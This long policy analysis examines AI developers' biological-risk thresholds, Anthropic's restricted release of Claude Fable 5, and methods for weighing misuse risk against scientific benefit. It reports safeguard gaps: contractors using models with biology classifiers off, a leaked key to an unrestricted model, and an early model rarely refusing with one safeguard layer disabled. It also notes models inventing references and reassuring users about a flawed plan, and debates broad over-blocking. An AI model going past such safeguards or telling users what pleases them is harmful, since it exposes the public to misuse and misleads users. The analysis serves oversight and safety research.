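| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
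| Google tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | The model could enable them to pose a material risk of an attack causing "significant" harm | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Google critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | The same, but for "severe" harm | A safety case before general release, and stronger security |

In Anthropic's definition of CB-2, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The specialist is one of perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023.

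The fixed comparison matters because it measures the total improvement across models. OpenAI does something similar, using 2021 as its baseline. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could together give a team enough help to build a weapon without any single release looking dangerous.

Google sorts people by resources instead of training. A biologist with a doctorate and a small budget therefore seems to belong to the same group as an amateur with the same budget, so a model that helped only the biologist could still reach the threshold. This avoids part of the problem with thresholds written for beginners, but even a large amount of help to a wealthy state programme may not count.

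Developers also make very different commitments about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to pause at CB-2. Its policy includes a tougher standard, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal a model or reliably bypass its safeguards, but Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

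All three companies may also consider what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If an Anthropic Risk Report relies heavily on an argument about competitors, it must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

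OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising it. Cybersecurity prompted the revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, identifies Astra as the first model the company has rated Critical in any field, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement also sets out the safeguards Astra would need, so even OpenAI can release a model rated Critical under stricter conditions.

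### The gap between the two levels

Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5 shows how a model can fall between thresholds. The company expected the model to materially help an expert team working on a novel weapon, which is a serious danger. But CB-2 depends only on whether the model could replace world-class specialists, and Anthropic judged that it mostly could not.

Until May 2026, CB-2 covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, read very literally, this wording already covered that model and many others, since they make such teams more productive in general. The company had meant much greater help, comparable to having a world-leading expert always on hand, and said it would probably revise the text.

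It did so on 26 May, two weeks before publishing the Mythos 5 system card. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification, not a substantive change. The company has a reasonable case, because it had explained its interpretation in April. But anyone who relied on the old text would have expected action sooner. A team that finishes in one year instead of four has received significant help, even if the model has not replaced anybody.

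The revision also broadened the threshold in one way, by including weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19. The old version applied only to weapons that could do far more.

A team that already employs a world-leading specialist, as some state programmes may, now falls outside the definition because it does not need the model to replace one. In April Anthropic said it was uncertain how far Mythos Preview might accelerate weapons work by groups that already had the expertise, and a test based on replacing a specialist does not measure that.

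OpenAI's thresholds have a similar gap in a different place. The Critical level mentions experts only where the model enables them to develop a new threat, and the High level covers known threats only where the model helps novices. A model that made an expert much faster at producing a known agent would not clearly meet either description.

The gap matters less because safeguards apply to everyone who uses the public model. Once a model has crossed CB-1, its classifiers screen an experienced virologist's questions as well as a student's. How much additional research the classifiers should cover depends on CB-2. Help with a known weapon is a fairly narrow category, but research that could lead to a new one overlaps with much of ordinary biology.

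Anthropic also blocked almost all biology in Claude Fable 5 at launch, although it had concluded that the underlying model did not meet the CB-2 threshold. This was more cautious than its policy required. Because the precaution was voluntary, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it or predict whether the company will take it again.

### Should help to experts be the trigger?

Some people who work on biological risk think developers should watch experts first. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so they should be able to use a model's new ability before beginners can. If a threshold depends on a trial showing that laypeople succeed with a model, trained people may have been using the same ability for a year or more by the time the model crosses it.

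Past attacks offer some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. A senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aum's attempts at biological weapons failed despite its members' education, which suggests that people with some training can still lack specific knowledge of the kind a good model is well suited to supply.

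The argument is weaker against what developers do than against the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, for example, was written for people with basic training, but it led the company to add safeguards to Opus 4 without waiting for laypeople to succeed in a laboratory. The large trial published in 2026 later found that models of that period gave beginners little benefit.

The main reply is that laypeople far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 would-be attackers. If the country has 200,000 biologists with doctorates and the same proportion holds among them, the expected number of attackers with a doctorate in biology is only 0.2. Experts can also draw on colleagues, specialist literature and their own experience, so a model may make less difference to their chances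 of success.

In the earlier example of a project with ten independent steps, a model raised the expert's chance of finishing from 11% to 35%. With 0.2 expert attackers, this adds about 0.05 expected successes. If the model raises laypeople's chance of completing each step from 20% to 50%, the 300 lay attackers add about 0.3 expected successes, six times as many. But if it raises their chance only to 30%, they add less than 0.002, and experts account for nearly all the added successes.

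The numbers are invented, and people with a doctorate may be more or less likely than others to want to do harm. The calculation still shows why both sides have a point. While models give beginners only modest help, most of the added risk comes from experts. As the help to beginners improves, they come to account for most of the added risk because there are more of them. This shift can happen quickly because small gains on every step multiply. A developer that tracks only how much its models help beginners will miss the earlier risk from experts, while tracking only the help to experts could lead it to underestimate the later and possibly larger risk from beginners.

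It is harder to say what a developer should do when it finds that its model helps experts. A threshold for help to experts that is set too low would restrict medical research whenever a model became more useful for that research. This risk is a good reason to require more evidence before acting on help to experts, but it does not justify leaving that help out of the thresholds.

### The outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding

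Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. The outside group MCNAIR agreed, based on the public evidence, that this was probably right, but objected to how Anthropic reached the conclusion.

MCNAIR's first concern was that so much depended on exercises with a few people, perhaps fewer than ten experts in some cases. Such exercises are also slow, because experts must spend days writing and grading plans. They may take too long if models improve quickly and companies have less time to test them before release. Yet Anthropic did not appear to have introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May.

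The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, in which people and models analysed and designed RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a limit on how much text it could process. MCNAIR compared the price of the model's allowance with specialists' pay and estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a test with a tight limit can underestimate what a well-funded team could achieve with the model.

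This is a fair criticism, and Anthropic could easily address it by publishing how the score changes as the allowance grows. The criticism probably would not overturn the finding, because Anthropic's case depended mainly on weaknesses that experts saw in the model's judgement and ideas. A much higher score on sequence design would not show that the model had overcome them.

MCNAIR's most serious objection was that nobody outside Anthropic seemed to have checked the biological and chemical assessment. Anthropic had given outside groups a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 for some other dangers, such as a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes, but it disclosed nothing similar for biology. The reviewers wanted an independent group to see the unpublished evidence, question Anthropic about it and publish a conclusion.

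Anthropic does not seem to have published a reply. It has used outside testers in this field before, and reported in April that external groups, including government organisations, had tested Mythos Preview for risks including chemical and biological ones. But testing a model is different from auditing the company's conclusion about it, which requires access to the experts' full comments and Anthropic's reasoning from them. Because the threshold depends so heavily on judgement, outsiders would find mistakes in that conclusion the hardest to see.

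### Intermediate warning levels

One proposed remedy is to add warning levels between the existing thresholds. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a LessWrong forum post, argues for this. To conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, a company needs evidence that the model could help with the whole process of making a novel weapon, but a single step where the evidence is missing or doubtful is enough to conclude that it has not. Since nobody can ethically test the whole process, some evidence will always be missing, and this pushes the judgement towards "not crossed".

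The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2, but developers would also track the individual obstacles between a team and a weapon. They might measure how long a task takes with and without the model, or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. They would decide beforehand how large an improvement should trigger new protections. If a model passed that threshold, the developer would have to add the protections or explain publicly why it had not.

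In the crop-protection exercise, graders estimated such a large time saving that it would have crossed almost any threshold based on time. That would have been a useful warning only if the estimate was sound and the speed carried over to dangerous projects. With so few teams, chance could also push a less extreme result above or below the threshold.

A badly chosen trigger would also bring back the problem with the old wording of CB-2. Models save biologists time on writing, coding and reading papers, which makes them more productive at everything, including dangerous work. Every good model would reach a warning level that counted all these savings. The warning level would have to focus on the few steps where a lack of expertise stops people.

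Some suitable measurements already exist. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In a second test, the model invents new computational biology methods, which are scored separately for accuracy and originality. Both tests measure scientific judgement, which is close to what Anthropic's experts found lacking in Mythos Preview. But OpenAI calls the tests exploratory, which suggests that no decision yet depends on reaching a particular score.

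Google has come closest to adopting an intermediate level. Its tracked level, introduced in April 2026, requires a response before a model reaches the critical level. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the two biological levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google does not explain where significant harm becomes severe. The new level therefore gives an earlier warning about smaller attacks but does not separate help for beginners from help for experts.

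OpenAI's experience suggests that a risk level is useful only if it affects what the developer does. The company used to rate models as low, medium, high or critical, but dropped the two lowest ratings in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. An intermediate biology level would need its own response, such as extending the classifiers to a particular kind of research or limiting some functions to vetted users. Anthropic has written that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for models that automate AI research, but it has not proposed the same for biology.

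### Developers as judges of their own models

Each of these companies writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and decides whether its model has crossed them. It also earns money from releasing the model. This conflict of interest can affect even an honest company's decision, because terms such as "significantly help" and "functionally substitute" are vague enough to interpret in its own favor. The pressure to do so is probably greatest where crossing a threshold would restrict the company most, as with OpenAI's promise to halt development.

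Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. For now, it relies partly on its own staff. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Until July, all employees with regular clearance received it. Anthropic says it narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Staff can also report suspected violations anonymously.

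Self-policing has uncovered some mistakes. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that all of them posed minimal risk. That may well be true, but the company was assessing its own lapses, which it had also found itself.

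Internal checks also depend on the people who carry them out keeping their jobs and influence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can do little to verify either account, and the text of OpenAI's framework would be the same whether or not the team exists.

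Outside testing can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards before release, as it did with OpenAI's most recent flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October, three weeks before the public release. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused a type of request that it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. The version with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the public might never have been exposed to this weakness in the backup safeguards.

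SecureBio had four days to produce its first findings and 18 days to deliver its final report, and OpenAI decided what to do with them. Anthropic promises in its policy to get a full external review only when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times, but a model could cross CB-2 without any outsider having to examine the evidence.

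## How was Claude Fable 5 released after tests showed that it could help experts?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released a model that it believed could, without safeguards, significantly help a well-resourced group develop a biological weapon. The public version, Claude Fable 5, redirected almost every biology question to an older, weaker model, while a few vetted partners got the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later loosened the limits on biology questions and released two newer versions, but it still gave the public a more restricted version than vetted partners.

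Nearly everything known about this decision comes from Anthropic. The company ran most of the tests and made the final judgement itself, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but have to take most of the evidence on trust.

### A close call on CB-2

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, though with significant uncertainty. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

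The best evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was the crop-protection exercise, in which general biologists with the model did better overall than specialists. Anthropic also gave weight to the views of experts who had tried to get dangerous help from the model in controlled tests. These experts called it the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said independently that it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

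The test with altered shells of a harmless virus supported the same conclusion. In some runs, Anthropic gave its models public data from a different variety of the virus. Several earlier Claude models relied too much on these data and did worse than without them. Mythos 5 did about equally well with or without the data, which Anthropic took as a sign that it had become better at judging which evidence to trust.

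In a test of RNA design, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model's predictions would have ranked in the top tenth of that group, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. The company treats such results only as an early warning, because designing a sequence is a small part of any real project.

The tests also found weaknesses in the model's originality and judgement. It was good at combining published knowledge but rarely suggested anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to propose complicated designs rather than simpler ones that were more likely to work. When it went beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. It also tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan even after identifying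 a flaw in it. It underestimated how errors add up over a long project.

Anthropic saw the model's effects in a trial where five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

These weaknesses matter for CB-2 because leading specialists are valuable largely for telling a team which approaches will fail. Anthropic also saw the model invent references and lose track of instructions in long sessions. It left these faults out of its main reasons because it expected that better prompts and supporting software could fix much of the problem. This was sensible, since a finding of safety should not depend on faults that a competent user could correct.

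Anthropic also lists as a limitation that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so the designs may be better or worse than the graders thought. In addition, most of the expert testers used an earlier version of the model, which was trained not to refuse but still held back on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic doubts that this changed its conclusions. Any effect would have made the model look weaker than it was.

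### Weak ideas or novel hypotheses?

Anthropic described the model's originality quite differently to customers in its launch announcement, published the same day as the system card. It called Mythos 5 its first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". Anthropic's scientists compared hypotheses in molecular biology without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos models to those from the weaker Opus models about 80% of the time. A laboratory working independently on the same problem found support for one of the hypotheses, which proposed a new mechanism for a bacterial protein.

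Both accounts can be true. A hypothesis can be better than a weaker model's without being very original, and proposing a mechanism is easier than designing something that works. A research group can also discard nine bad hypotheses and keep the tenth, while a team building a weapon has to get a long series of decisions right.

Still, each account suited its purpose. Anthropic meant the announcement to attract users, and in the system card it had to explain why the model had not crossed a threshold. One of its two main reasons for that conclusion was that the model's ideas were weak, so it would help to have the same reviewers judge the model's originality on both kinds of task.

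### One model with two sets of restrictions

Anthropic's earlier safety classifiers blocked a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research. It therefore kept the narrow classifiers and added much broader ones to Fable 5.

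| Request to the public version | At launch in June | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding symptoms or a lab result | Usually went to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 usually answers |
| Professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Went to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Help with a biological weapon | Blocked by the narrow classifiers, which also protect the Opus models | The same |

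Anthropic's apps tell users about each fallback, but developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves. If a laboratory hasn't done this, a long automated analysis could stop instead of continuing with the weaker model.

The company also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that it could detect attacks spread over many separate requests.

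Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to cybersecurity teams and infrastructure providers, and lifted the restrictions on cybersecurity for them. It planned to admit a small number of biology researchers in the following weeks. But three days after the launch, it suspended both versions because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 by early August.

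### Why Anthropic did not wait

Anthropic knew that the broad block would frustrate people with harmless questions. A precise classifier takes time to build because it has to learn exactly where harmless biology ends and withstand attempts to trick it. Anthropic launched with an imprecise one because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

Apart from the annoyance, the broad block left biologists no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the launch. It sent them to Opus 4.8, the model they would have used during those weeks anyway. Users in other fields got the new model sooner than they would have with a delay.

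A delay would not clearly have reduced the risk either. It is easier to block nearly all biology reliably than to block only the dangerous part. More time would mainly have made the classifier more precise, which would have let more biology through.

But the argument holds only if the broad classifiers worked, and Anthropic's launch announcement contains little evidence that the biology ones did. The robustness tests it describes, including over 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders competing for rewards, were of the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic could have used a few more weeks to test the biology classifiers in a similar way or to get an outside review of its judgement on CB-2, and either would have been a better reason to wait than the inconvenience to biologists.

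### The August update

Users immediately noticed how broad the block was. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator thezvi recommended the model but called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had reported that fallbacks for all restricted subjects combined occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average doesn't show how unevenly the fallbacks were spread across users. If 2% of sessions were about biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the total would still be well under 5%, but biologists would hardly be able to use the model.

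Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

Patients, students and healthcare workers gained most, because they could now get Fable 5's help with symptoms, test results, coursework and clinical tasks. Professional researchers gained much less. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, since requests in dual-use fields still went to the weaker model.

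The 85% figure is therefore little help in judging how much the fallbacks hinder science. Suppose that 1,000 requests used to trigger a fallback, 850 of them everyday questions and 150 from working biologists. An update that stopped fallbacks for all the everyday questions but none of the biologists' requests would cut the total by 85%. The real proportions are unknown, but most people who ask about biology are not biologists.

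The figure also does not measure safety, which depends on how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include a rate. Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin, but a smaller one than in June. The update therefore needed stronger evidence that the classifier works than the launch did.

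### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was modestly more capable than its predecessor but still below CB-2, again with some uncertainty. The model scored highest on most of Anthropic's life-science tests, but the biology experts who had tried both versions rated the new one equal to or worse than the old one.

Fable 5.1 also had familiar faults. It tended to reassure users that practical obstacles did not matter until someone challenged it, and it kept returning to the same design however people phrased the request. Reviewers found that some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten and others were guesses. Although Fable 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic gave it the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, citing its advanced abilities in biology.

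Anthropic kept the two configurations for version 5.2, with Mythos 5.2 available only to vetted organisations. On a benchmark of scientific computing work, Anthropic reports 74.6% for the public version and 75.3% for the vetted one, and attributes the difference to the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards hinder scientists as a whole very little. A larger effect on virologists might not show up in these scores, because the benchmark covers many kinds of science and may contain few of the tasks that the classifiers restrict.

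The models that Anthropic restricts less have been catching up with the Mythos models. On a test of designing new proteins, Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, while Opus 5.5, a later model from the family that handles the fallbacks, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. The gap had already narrowed on practical virology questions. Opus 4.8, the fallback model in June, scored 47% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 56% for Mythos 5. Its replacement, Opus 5, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the original form of the test. On an updated form, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%.

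When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it judged that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and it uses Opus 5 as the fallback because it considers it weaker in biology. If both the test scores and that judgement are right, Opus 5 must be weaker mostly at longer and more complicated research. On a single virology question, the switch to Opus 5 now seems to make little difference to how much help a scientist or someone with bad intentions gets. The narrow classifiers on the Opus models therefore have to provide most of the protection for such questions.

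### The risks Anthropic admitted

A classifier protects a model only while people use it through the developer's own systems, so it would not help if a sophisticated state stole the weights. Anthropic admitted that a determined attempt by such a state could well succeed. It kept the security measures it had introduced for Opus 4 and said it was still developing its protection against this threat.

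The company also said it did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that its model was easier to get at than others on the market. The first point is reassuring if true, but a state's priorities can change quickly once a model becomes more useful. The second is less reassuring because it could be true even if every developer's security were too weak to stop a state.

People can also reach an unrestricted model without stealing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that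 many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations for dangerous biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, but it said the discovery makes it more likely that other, unknown failures of this kind exist.

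In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. Nobody took any model weights, and Anthropic cut off the access on the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

Both failures ended before the June launch, and neither involved Fable 5. They are still relevant to its release because a split release works only if the developer controls every copy of the less restricted version and every route to it. The classifiers on Anthropic's public products may have worked well throughout those eleven months, but tens of thousands of people could use its models without those classifiers.

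### Did the safeguards justify the release?

If the classifiers had worked perfectly, the release would have given the public no new help with biology, because anyone who asked a restricted question would have received either an answer from a model that was already available or no answer. Any added biological risk therefore had to come from other sources, such as requests that the classifiers missed. Fable 5 was also better at general work such as coding and research, which could make any large project easier, including a harmful one.

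The risk of theft comes mostly from training the model rather than releasing it. Serving a model to many customers may create more opportunities for theft, but a state could have tried to steal Fable 5's weights even if Anthropic had withheld it from the public. People who find this risk unacceptable have a stronger case against training such models before the security is ready than against releasing one with biology blocked.

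Critics of the release can point out that Anthropic called the possible misuse catastrophic and said its conclusion about CB-2 was much less clear than before. Launching earlier gave users only weeks or months of extra use, and even a small chance that the classifiers would fail might outweigh that benefit when the possible harm is so large. The company also had a commercial reason to find the risk low, and no outsider had checked its conclusion.

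Anthropic (2026) published misuse cases in September that show who such a failure might help. Several involved biologists with state support. The people in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is weak evidence that the block on Fable 5 kept such people away from the stronger model, because Fable 5 was available for only a small part of the period. But it does show that people whose work worries Anthropic were using the family of models that handles the fallbacks.

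The June release seems defensible on biology grounds. The block was very broad and applied to everyone, so the public would still have received biology answers from Opus even if Anthropic had been wrong that the model was below the CB-2 threshold. The August update is harder to assess because it relied on a finer distinction between harmless and dangerous requests, and Anthropic published less evidence about how well the classifier makes that distinction.

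### Did the blocking cost science too much?

Anthropic's own examples suggest that Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, could be very useful. The company's protein specialists found that it made parts of the drug design process about ten times faster. The model worked on 14 protein targets, choosing and running the design tools itself, and produced strong candidates for nine of them. In another project, it spent more than a week analysing data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, largely on its own. The program it built to identify cells with the same role in different species outperformed one that other researchers had published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller.

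These results are impressive, but they do not mean that the block delayed new medicines by a similar factor. If a drug takes ten years to develop and the accelerated part of the design work takes one year, doing that part ten times faster saves about eleven months, or 9% of the total. A candidate drug also has to succeed in laboratory and clinical tests, which a model can't shorten much.

Scientists also lost less than the full value of Fable 5, because they could still use Opus, the fallback model. Their loss was the difference between the two models, and nobody has published a measurement of how much this slowed biologists' work. The difference was probably largest for long projects like those in Anthropic's examples, and by the summer it was small for ordinary technical questions.

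The block affected some biologists more than others, though. A large company or well-known institute could hope to join Anthropic's vetting programme, while a small laboratory might have neither the time to apply nor the standing to be accepted. For the first few months, a temporary block with a good fallback model was probably reasonable because it allowed everyone else to use Fable 5. The block becomes harder to defend the longer professional biologists have to rely on a vetting programme that some of them can't get into.

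## How can the added risk be weighed against the benefits?

Blocking advanced biology may prevent an attack, but it may also delay a cure. To weigh one against the other, a developer has to estimate how many attacks a less restricted release would add and how much good it would do. For any one group of users, the number of added attacks is the product of three others:

**Added attacks = people with access × share with harmful intent × rise in their chance of success**

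The expected loss from a release is the number of successful attacks it is expected to add each year, multiplied by the harm each would do. This is an average over many imagined repeats of the same situation. If a release adds 0.01 attacks a year and each would kill 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, although in about 99 years out of 100 the release would cause no deaths.

### Why the number of steps matters

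For biological attacks, this way of thinking draws on the risk-chain model that Sandberg and Nelson (2020) proposed in *Who Should We Fear More*. They treat an attack as a chain of steps, starting with the intention to attack, and assume that a person must complete every step. In the model, people with a lot of skill and resources are rare but more likely to succeed at each step. A successful attack would probably come from one of them, but as the number of steps falls, the far more numerous weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

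Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 beginners each have a 30% chance of completing each step of a task, and a single expert has a 95% chance. If the task has ten steps, we should expect about 100 times as many successes from the expert as from all the beginners together. With six steps, the expected successes are about equal, and with three, the beginners together have about 30 times as many as the expert. An AI model that does whole steps for its users, leaving them fewer to complete, could therefore shift the danger from experts to laypeople. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) calls the spread of dangerous abilities to more people "diffusion", and the strengthening of people who already have them "amplification".

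Sandberg and Nelson also found that the hardest step limits people most. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 1% chance of completing the tenth will succeed about 0.4% of the time. Perfect help with the nine easier steps raises this only to 1%. If the hardest step is laboratory work, a model can greatly improve a person's written plan without making an attack much more likely.

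Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that people can complete some steps in more than one way, so a calculation that includes only one route underestimates the risk. For example, two independent routes with a 10% chance of success each give a 19% chance of getting past the step. The researchers also expect laboratory automation and biological design tools to weaken barriers that are now mostly physical.

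### A worked example

The numbers in this table are also invented. The last column repeats the expert case with a much lower rate of harmful intent.

| | Laypeople | Experts | Experts, lower intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with harmful intent | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected number of attackers | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
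| Chance of success without the model | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| Added attacks | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The model makes laypeople ten times as likely to succeed and experts only twice as likely. In the first comparison, experts still account for 11 times as many added attacks as laypeople, because their chance of success rises by one percentage point and they are more likely to want to do harm. With the lower rate of harmful intent among experts and the same help from the model, laypeople account for nine times as many as experts. The two groups account for equal numbers of added attacks when about one expert in 1.1 million has harmful intent, which is close to the rate assumed for laypeople.

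The formula also assumes that the model does not change how many people attempt an attack, but more people may try if an attack looks easier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) therefore treats the number of attempts and their rate of success as separate questions. Anterola and colleagues use a more general calculation. They multiply attempts, chance of success and harm, first with AI and then without it, and subtract the second result from the first. If the model in the example also doubled the number of laypeople who try, from 10 to 20, laypeople would add 0.0019 attacks instead of 0.0009.

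### Nobody has measured intent

Researchers can test how much a model helps, at least on harmless tasks, but they cannot test how many people would start an epidemic if they could. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate that number from past attempts to obtain biological weapons, from other rare crimes such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, and from surveys of experts and forecasters. He considered only attacks by one to five people acting without a larger group or a state, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people.

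His central guess was that 0.3 in every million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in every million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The top of his range for each figure was 100 times the bottom. He thought biologists were more likely to try because they know the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding.

From these and other estimates, Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI help. He then imagined a model that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a fairly complex virus, and also helps them plan an attack. With no safeguards, the yearly chance would rise to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% ranges for the yearly chance are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without advanced AI help and 0.15% to 13% with the imagined model.

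Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were similar, at 0.1% and 0.6%. They had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The imagined model also helps laypeople far more than models did in the 2025 laboratory trial, so the 1% figure is not an estimate of the risk from that generation of models.

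Righetti's figures show the same reversal as the risk-chain model. Without AI, biologists account for about 70% of the attacks he expects. In his AI scenario, which also doubles the share of graduates who try, biologists account for roughly a fifth.

His estimate leaves out large groups and states. Hersman and Nelson argue in TIME that companies and policymakers focus too much on this kind of lone virus terrorist and neglect other dangers. A full assessment would repeat the calculation for each kind of attacker and add up the results.

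Even past attacks are a poor guide to intent, because people disagree about why there have been so few. In *Biosecurity 2026*, Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The participants believed that almost no terrorist organisation wants biological weapons. Terrorists usually want a dramatic attack that people immediately link to their cause, whereas an outbreak takes time to notice and is hard to trace. Apocalyptic groups may be an exception, but participants thought these groups were rare and too small to have the necessary resources. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the near absence of attacks "has no good explanation".

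*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that attacks have been rare mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could.

If the workshop participants are right, a more helpful model would add few attacks because hardly anyone would use it for one, but the same model could be very dangerous if the forum post is right. We can't tell which is right from the historical record, because both explanations lead us to expect few attacks so far.

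*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a more systematic way to handle such guesses. Analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how much a given test score should change each factor, and run simulations to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. This makes disagreements easier to find, but it can't supply the missing data. Cybersecurity analysts can correct a bad estimate with records of real attacks, but Anterola and colleagues note that nobody has observed any of the three main quantities for the biological attacks that matter most. They tried to derive a common danger threshold for biology and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number.

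### Comparing one release with another

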